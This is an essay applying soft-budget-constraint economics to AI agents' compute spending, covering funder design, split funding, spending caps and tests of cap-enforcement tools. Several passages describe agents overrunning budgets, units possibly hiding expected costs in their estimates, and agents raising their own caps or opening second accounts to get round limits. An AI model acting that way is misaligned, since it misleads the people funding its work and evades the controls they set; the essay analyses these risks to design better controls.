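In the closest thing to a rescue experiment, Ramp Labs built and tested the funder, a controller that decides whether a coding agent gets more budget when it reaches its token limit. The test set contained 100 such cases, half of which would succeed with more tokens. The controller earned 1 point for approving a run that would succeed, nothing for approving one that would fail, and half a point for any refusal. Its best strategy was therefore to approve every run that was more likely than not to succeed.

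This scoring measures how well the controller judges a run's prospects, but not how approvals affect later requests. A controller that scored perfectly would rescue any promising run, including one that should never have started. It would still have the full commitment problem, and the scores would not show whether the coding agents had come to rely on rescues.

Nabi and colleagues also leave this question open. They note that their experiment cannot show what happens when people override caps, resubmit stopped runs or adjust budgets over several months.

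No published experiment appears to have varied how much an agent expects to be rescued while keeping its work the same. The central claim about AI units, that they request and use more compute when they expect someone to cover an overrun, is therefore untested.

An experimenter could easily test this by giving identical AI units the same work, price and grant, along with a log of ten earlier overruns. The finance office would have covered none of the overruns in one group's log, five in another's and all ten in a third's. A fourth group would get an unrelated log of the same length, because even an irrelevant sentence changed the results of Nabi and colleagues by 7 points. Leftover credits would have to count towards each agent's score to give it a reason to save.

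At a price of 40 credits, units that behaved like the one in the earlier price example would buy 60 hours if the log showed no rescues, 80 if it showed five and 100 if it showed ten. The experimenter should also ask each unit beforehand how much help it expects. If all three groups bought the same amount and gave the same answer, the log would not have changed their expectations, and the experiment would provide little evidence about Kornai's theory. If their answers differed but their purchases did not, the units would have expected rescue without buying more because of it, and the theory would not describe them.

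## Arrangements that make a refusal to pay credible, and what they cost

A funder pays the second tranche of a training run that costs 2 and is worth 1.5 because, once the first tranche is spent, it gains more by finishing the run than by stopping it. Announcing a stricter policy does not change this, so a company that wants its units to believe its refusals has to change what the funder gains by paying or take away the funder's power to pay. Economists have worked out several ways to do this for banks and governments, and most have a rough counterpart for compute.

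### A funder that counts only returns

In the training example, a funder who looks only at returns stops the poor run, because stopping yields 0.3 and finishing yields 0.2. A company can therefore harden its budgets by letting someone with narrower interests than its own decide whether to keep funding a run. It could pay a manager according to the returns from her compute pool, or make returns the only objective of an AI allocator.

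Kenneth Rogoff made a similar argument about central banks in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985). A government that keeps giving in to inflation can do better by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. But such a banker responds too little to economic shocks.

A funder who counts only returns will also refuse some worthwhile runs. If the finished run would bring other departments a benefit of 0.8, it is worth 2.3 in total and costs 2, so the company should want it from the start. But that benefit doesn't appear in the funder's returns, so she still compares 0.2 with 0.3 and stops the run. A unit that foresees this won't propose the run. The company could avoid the loss by charging the other departments for the model, which would turn their benefit into a return.

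The arrangement fails if the unit can appeal to an executive who cares about the whole company. She would still rather finish the poor run, so she overrules the strict funder.

### Two funders instead of one

Dewatripont and Maskin's remedy was to divide the money between lenders. Maskin and Xu explain it with a simplified model in which good projects are fast and need one unit of capital, while poor ones are slow and need two. The first bank can improve a slow project's chances by supervising it, but each improvement costs more than the last.

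Suppose a slow training run pays 3 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The funder's engineers can raise the probability of success to *p* by checking the data and watching the run, which costs 2*p*². A single funder that provides both tranches does best at *p* = 0.75. It expects to receive 2.25 and spends 1.125 on supervision, which leaves 1.125. That is more than the second tranche costs, so the funder provides it, even though the run as a whole loses 0.875.

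Now suppose the first funder has only one tranche, and the second has to come from someone who cannot see how closely the first is supervising. The second funder asks for a payment *D* if the run succeeds. The first funder now keeps only 3 − *D*, so it supervises less, and the probability of success falls to (3 − *D*)/4. The second funder can therefore expect

*D*(3 − *D*)/4

which is never more than about 0.56. Since the tranche costs 1, the second funder refuses. A unit that knows this has no reason to submit a slow run.

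A company would find the banks' situation hard to copy. Two compute pools inside one company have the same owner, and a finance office can move credits between them. The second funder can also read the run's logs, so it may know as much as the first. To prevent that, the company would have to withhold information from its own staff.

Accenture's rule for Claude also splits the funding between the centre and a project. But a project manager probably knows more about the work than the central office does, so a lack of information is unlikely to make her refuse. She may have a better reason to refuse if the client's contract is fixed-price, because extra token costs then reduce Accenture's own margin. Fixed-price contracts make up more than 65 per cent of Accenture's bookings, according to Cohen (2026) in *Our AI agent experience*, an opinion piece written with Joe Mohen. Accenture has also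 kept the power to withdraw access. Cox reports that Accenture warned staff in its announcement that having a project to pay did not guarantee continued use of Claude, and one employee said they had lost access altogether.

Dewatripont and Maskin acknowledge that using two funders creates a bias against slow projects, including profitable ones. Suppose a slow run would return 4.2. A single funder would spend 2 on supervision to make success certain and earn 0.2 after funding both tranches. With two funders, the second needs about 1.46 from a successful run to break even. The first then supervises less and expects only about 0.94, which doesn't cover its own tranche. It turns the run down, and the unit has to look for something quicker. Dewatripont and Maskin related this trade-off to the difference between "Anglo-Saxon" finance and the German and Japanese kind, in which firms relied more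 on large banks.

Split funding can also make it harder to fund work that benefits several payers. One Accenture employee told colleagues about using $500 to $1,000 of Claude a month to build a tool for several clients. The tool might be worth that much to Accenture even if no single project would gain enough to pay for it.

### Better uses for the same compute

A funder also has a reason to refuse a rescue if it has a better use for the compute. *Soft Budget Constraints and Banking in Transition Economies* (Berglöf and Roland, 1998) applies this idea to banks, which can finance a new project instead of refinancing an old one.

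Take a funder who looks only at returns, and suppose that a stopped run is worth nothing. A good run returns 1.8 and a finished poor run returns 1.2. With one tranche to spend, the funder can finish an old poor run and receive 1.2, or start a new run. If the new run is good, it returns 1.8. If it is poor, it will need another tranche later, so it returns only 1.2 − 1 = 0.2. When a share *q* of new runs are good, starting a new one is better if

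1.8*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*) > 1.2

which means *q* above 0.625. Old runs therefore lose their rescue once more than 62.5 per cent of new ones are good.

Units' expectations can affect which side of that line the company ends up on. Suppose half of all potential runs are good. If units expect a rescue, they submit everything, so *q* is 0.5 and a new run is worth only 1.0. The funder then prefers to finish old runs, as the units expected. If units expect a refusal, they submit only their good runs, so a new run is worth 1.8 and the funder does refuse. The same company could settle into either pattern, so a short period of strictness might have a lasting effect, as long as there are enough good runs to keep the processors busy.

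This works only while compute is scarce. A funder with a spare tranche can start the new run and still gain 0.2 by finishing the old one, so buying more processors can soften budgets. But scarcity also means that some good runs have to wait. The funder also has little reason to refuse a rescue if good proposals are rare, as they may be in a company whose units have grown used to rescues.

A finance office that tends to overlook the queue for processors would have a better reason to refuse a second tranche if each request came with a list of the runs that would have to wait.

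### A second unit that can do the work

Segal's monopolist and the testing department both turn down a free improvement because the funder can't do without them. Suppose a second unit can also test the software, and moving the work there would cost 10,000 credits. The company will then pay at most 10,000 to keep the first department going, which doesn't cover its shortfall of 30,000. The department can no longer gain from running a shortfall, so it makes the improvement.

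Keeping a second unit ready duplicates work, because someone has to maintain a second set of tests and keep a second group of agents familiar with the software. The improvement saves 40,000 credits a quarter, which turns a shortfall of 30,000 into a surplus of 10,000. If the duplication costs more than the improvement saves, the company would do better to tolerate the slow tests.

Duplication may be cheaper with AI units than with human ones, because a company can copy an agent. But copies tend to make the same mistakes, and two departments that run the same model may overrun in the same week. Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007) describe a similar problem in *Too Many to Fail*. When one bank fails, the healthy banks can buy it, but when many fail together, the regulator has to rescue some of them. Banks therefore have a reason to take the same risks as their competitors. A company that wants a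 credible alternative to its testing department should probably build that alternative on a different model.

### Budgets devolved to divisions

A company can also give each division its own share of the pool and let the division's head decide whom to rescue. Qian and Roland (1998) studied the equivalent for governments in *Federalism and the Soft Budget Constraint*. In their model, local governments attract investment by building infrastructure, so one that subsidises a failing firm has less to spend on infrastructure and may lose investment to its neighbours. The local government therefore loses more from a rescue than the country as a whole does, because investment that leaves one region usually goes to another.

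Suppose a division's head has one tranche left. Spending it on a poor run adds 1.3, as in the training example. Spending it on better tools would bring the division 1.4, but 0.5 of that is work another division would otherwise have done. The head therefore chooses the tools and refuses the rescue. Headquarters would have rescued the run, because it values the tools at only 0.9.

In the example, the company gives up 1.3 today for 0.9, in the hope that units will stop proposing poor runs. Divisions also spend too much on whatever attracts work from one another, much as local governments in Qian and Roland's model build too much infrastructure at the expense of services for residents.

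Devolution can also move the soft budget up a level. If headquarters covers divisions' overruns, a division head doesn't have to choose between better tools and a rescue, because she can pay for both and ask headquarters for more. Sweden's municipalities had their own budgets, yet central government often rescued them. Qian and Roland therefore combined local budgets with central control of money. In a company, the equivalent rule would be that no division can create compute credits.

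Software can keep the divisions' budgets within the total available. *Agent Contracts* (2026) proposes that when an agent hands out work to other agents, the budgets it passes on may not add up to more than its own. In 50 trials with researcher, analyst and reporter agents, this rule was never broken.

But a fixed total doesn't make each member's budget hard. The same proposal holds back 10 to 15 per cent as a reserve and returns any tokens an agent doesn't use to a shared pool. Suppose three agents get 30,000 tokens each out of 100,000, and the researcher finishes after using 18,000. The pool then holds 22,000 tokens, made up of the 10,000 in reserve and the 12,000 the researcher left. The researcher gains nothing by using less, and a reporter that expects to receive the pooled tokens has a soft budget even though the team cannot exceed 100,000.

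### Caps that work before the money is spent

*Agent Contracts* cites a case from late 2025 in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. The system had no budget limit, and nobody was watching the cost. A cap would have stopped the loop whether or not anyone expected a bailout, but many of the tools companies use to limit spending take effect too late.

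Khan tested five common tools for limiting an agent's spending on a task in which the agent keeps retrying, with a budget of two cents. All five let the agent overspend in all 30 trials. Three of them limit the number of steps, which is a poor guide to cost because some steps are much longer than others. In a similar test with other models, spending under step limits reached almost 14 times the budget. The other two tools track cost, but they check the total only after each call to the model, so the call that exceeds the budget always goes through.

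Khan's own software estimates the most a call could cost, reserves that amount, and refuses the call if the budget can't cover it. It never overspent in 30 trials, though these were nearly identical because the model ran at a setting that removes most randomness. A further 160 runs at varied settings produced no overspending either.

Agents that share a budget can overspend it even if each one checks the balance first. Khan gave three sub-agents a joint budget of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent, for calls that cost 23 units apiece. All three checked the balance before any of them had recorded its spending. Each saw enough money for its own call, and together they spent 69 units. They overspent in all 30 trials, but never when Khan added a lock, which lets only one agent at a time check the balance and reserve its share. Khan's wider collection adds feature requests and known gaps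 to the 63 incidents, and 11 of its 110 entries involve agents that hand work to sub-agents.

Khan found no case in which a tool had prevented an overrun before any user had paid for it, partly because few people report an overrun that didn't happen. The experiments are better evidence that checking afterwards is too late.

A strict check leaves part of the budget unused. With the lock, only one of the three sub-agents could run, because the software reserved 31 units for each call and two reservations exceeded the 60 available. Two calls would have cost only 46. Khan's default method typically reserves four to six times what a call actually costs. In a test with 40 tasks and a budget of five cents, it completed 22 tasks and refused 18 with almost a cent unspent. More exact estimates add one to two seconds to each call. Some providers also bill for hidden reasoning that a limit on output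 doesn't cover, so even a large reservation can be too small.

A cap that stops an agent between calls wastes less but is less exact. In one of the 50 trials in *Agent Contracts*, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the software halted it, because the software could count the tokens used in a call only after the call ended.

*Agent Contracts* also compared agents with and without limits on 70 programming problems. The limited agents used 90 per cent fewer tokens and solved 52.9 per cent of the problems, compared with 60 per cent for the others. The difference in success could be due to chance, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss, and a tighter cap lowered the score of Nabi and colleagues' model by 20 percentage points. The token budget probably explains little of the saving, because the limited agents used on average only about 3,500 of their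 50,000 tokens. A likelier reason seems to be that they could revise their work at most three times, while the others had six attempts.

### Who can raise the cap

A software spending cap stops an agent from spending without permission, but it doesn't solve the commitment problem if the funder is entitled to raise it. Suppose the company caps the training run at one tranche. A poor run halts there, but the funder still gains more by finishing it than by abandoning it, so she raises the cap.

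Accenture says that in some parts of the company, requests to lift individual spending limits arrive "by the hundreds each day". We cannot tell from this how many it grants. If one person handled 300 requests in an eight-hour day, she would have about a minute and a half for each. She could not judge whether the work was worth the money, so she would decide by default. The limits would be soft if she usually approved, and would stop some valuable work if she usually refused.

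A delay can make the cap more credible without taking the decision away from anyone. Suppose increases take effect only in the next quarter, and waiting reduces the value of the finished run from 1.5 to 1.1. Finishing the run would then yield 0.1 after subtracting the second tranche, while stopping would yield 0.2, so a funder who would have rescued the run without the delay will refuse. But good runs with genuine problems wait just as long. The company may therefore want an exception for emergencies, which would give units a reason to describe their overruns as emergencies.

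The company should also prevent agents from raising their own caps. Khan's software lets only approved parts of a program create a budget, but Khan points out that code outside the program can still bypass it. A limit that the model provider enforces on its own servers is harder to avoid. If agents can open a second account, though, even that limit will only shift the spending to the new account.

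### When a hard budget stops worthwhile work

In *Bailouts in Federations: Is a Hard Budget Constraint Always Best?*, Besfamille and Lockwood (2008) show that a hard budget constraint is not always best, because the prospect of paying for every overrun can discourage regional governments from starting worthwhile projects.

An AI unit could face the same choice. Suppose a project costs 1 and has a 30 per cent chance of needing another 1 to finish. The result is worth 2 to the company, but the unit is credited with only 1.2 because the rest of the benefit goes to other departments. The company would gain 2 − 1.3 = 0.7 on average. With a hard budget, the unit would expect to lose 0.1, so it doesn't start. If the funder promises to cover the extra 1, the unit expects to gain 0.2 and goes ahead.

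This is a good argument for helping the unit, but a rescue is only one way to help. The other departments could pay the unit 0.3 for the result. The unit would then start the project with a hard budget and still have a reason to keep the cost down. A rescue is easier to defend when nobody can identify the other beneficiaries in advance or measure their gains.

*Innovation and Bureaucracy under Soft and Hard Budget Constraints* (Qian and Xu, 1998) argues that a funder who can't stop bad projects later has to screen them more strictly at the start. Screening works fairly well for expensive projects with predictable results, so a soft budget does less damage there. When research is uncertain, strict screening delays new ideas and rejects some of the best. This complicates the common argument that research needs soft budgets because nobody can predict what it will cost.

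Suppose a company has four ideas for a training method and knows that one will work, but not which. A pilot of each costs 0.2, finishing one costs another 1, and the successful method is worth 3. With hard budgets, the company can run all four pilots, stop three and finish one, spending 1.8 for a net gain of 1.2. If it always finishes what it starts, trying all four would cost 4.8, more than the method is worth, so a committee picks one idea beforehand. If the committee is right half the time, the average net gain is only 0.3. A hard budget therefore makes it cheaper to try several ideas, as long as the pilots reveal which one works.

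Stopping a project early can be a mistake when its early results don't predict its final ones. An idea that looks poor after its pilot may only need more time, and a company that stops every such project will never learn which ones would have worked. Vahabi's point that soft budgets can fund innovation efficiently is strongest for this kind of research.

Cohen and Mohen, who both run AI businesses, make a different case against limits. They argue that companies should ask what a finished piece of work costs with and without AI, instead of how many tokens each employee may use. An agency quoted one of their companies $60,000 for a website. Three employees who had never built a website made one in three days, using a few hundred dollars' worth of tokens. The article's summary says that a company can recover from overspending in the next quarter, but not from being left behind.

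The comparison omits three people's wages for three days, though including them would hardly close the gap. More importantly, it shows the value of the whole project, while a budget mostly affects the last tokens people use. The first few hundred dollars may replace an agency, and the next few hundred may go on changes nobody notices. The writers also chose their own successes as examples.

A company can recover from a single overrun. But if it pays for every one, employees learn to expect that, and the next quarter's overrun will probably be larger.

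The article makes a good case against small, uniform limits. It estimates that an office worker who asks 30 questions a day uses only about $6 worth of tokens a month. Accenture found that fewer than 10 per cent of users and workflows account for the vast majority of the bill in nearly every deployment it examined. A low limit for everyone therefore affects mainly a small group, which may include both the most wasteful users and the most valuable ones. This supports larger budgets, but a company can grant those without making them soft.

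### A test for justified refinancing

A company can have good reasons to pay for a second tranche. To distinguish justified refinancing from a soft budget, it should ask whether it would have approved the run at the start if it had known how often such runs need more money. Asking whether the run is worth finishing doesn't separate the two cases, because the answer is yes in both.

Suppose two units each have a run that has used its first tranche. For both, finishing yields 0.5 and stopping yields 0.2. The first unit is trying a new method. Half of such runs finish on one tranche and gain 1.0, while the other half need two and lose 0.5, and nobody can tell beforehand which runs will need two. Refinancing is the better policy here, because the company gains an average of 0.25 per run if it finishes them all and 0.1 if it stops those that need a second tranche.

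The second unit knew from the start that its run would need two tranches. The company loses 0.5 by finishing such a run, and would lose nothing if the unit expected a refusal and did not request it. The two requests look the same when they reach the finance office, but only the first unit's passes the test.

To apply the test, the company needs to know what the unit expected. It can require every proposal to state the chance that the run will need a second tranche, then compare those estimates with what happens. With these numbers, a policy of finishing every run is worthwhile as long as no more than two-thirds need a second tranche. If a unit keeps predicting a one-in-ten chance but eight in ten of its runs need a second tranche, its runs fail the test. This is true whether the unit was hiding the cost or, like the agents in the forecasting experiments, was bad at estimating it.

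The company can also charge for the second tranche in advance. If half of a unit's runs need one, the unit pays 0.5, half the cost of a tranche, into a reserve for each run it starts, and the reserve covers the extra cost. Because the unit has paid for this insurance in advance, refinancing no longer softens its budget. The charge has to reflect how often the unit's past runs needed a second tranche. Otherwise, units with poor runs would pay the same as everyone else and draw out far more. New units have no record, so the company may have to guess their initial charge.

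### When an internal price restrains demand

An internal price can restrain a unit's demand for compute only if the unit has no cheaper way around it. This requires four conditions:

1. The funder refuses to cover overruns, and the unit expects it to.
2. Unspent credits keep their value.
3. The unit can't get compute through a side channel, such as another team's account.
4. The unit can't negotiate the price.

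The table uses the unit that values its next hour at 100 − *x* credits and has a budget of 2,400. It shows what happens when the company doubles the price from 40 to 80 credits an hour and one of the conditions fails.

| What goes wrong | Hours at price 40 | Hours at price 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 20 |
| The unit expects the funder to cover 90% of an overrun | 96 | 92 |
| Unspent credits lapse | 60 | 30 |
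| The unit can use 50 free hours on another team's account | 60 | 50 |
| The unit negotiates away half of the increase | 60 | 40 |

Expecting to be rescued causes the most harm here, but the ranking of causes depends on the numbers. If the other team's account had no limit, the unit would use 100 hours at either price.

The conditions also affect one another. When a company starts refusing top-ups, units have more reason to look for a side channel or argue for a discount. If it lets them keep unspent credits, a unit that has saved enough may go on buying as before for a while after a price rise, even though nobody has rescued it.

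A price can change without being negotiable. The company can raise it when processors are busy and lower it at night, as long as every unit pays the same price for the same service and no unit can get a lower one by complaining.

Meeting all four conditions makes agents pay for their compute, but it doesn't ensure that they consider the price when deciding how much to buy. If they buy compute at any price, as Haiku bought its tools, they will stop only when their credits run out.
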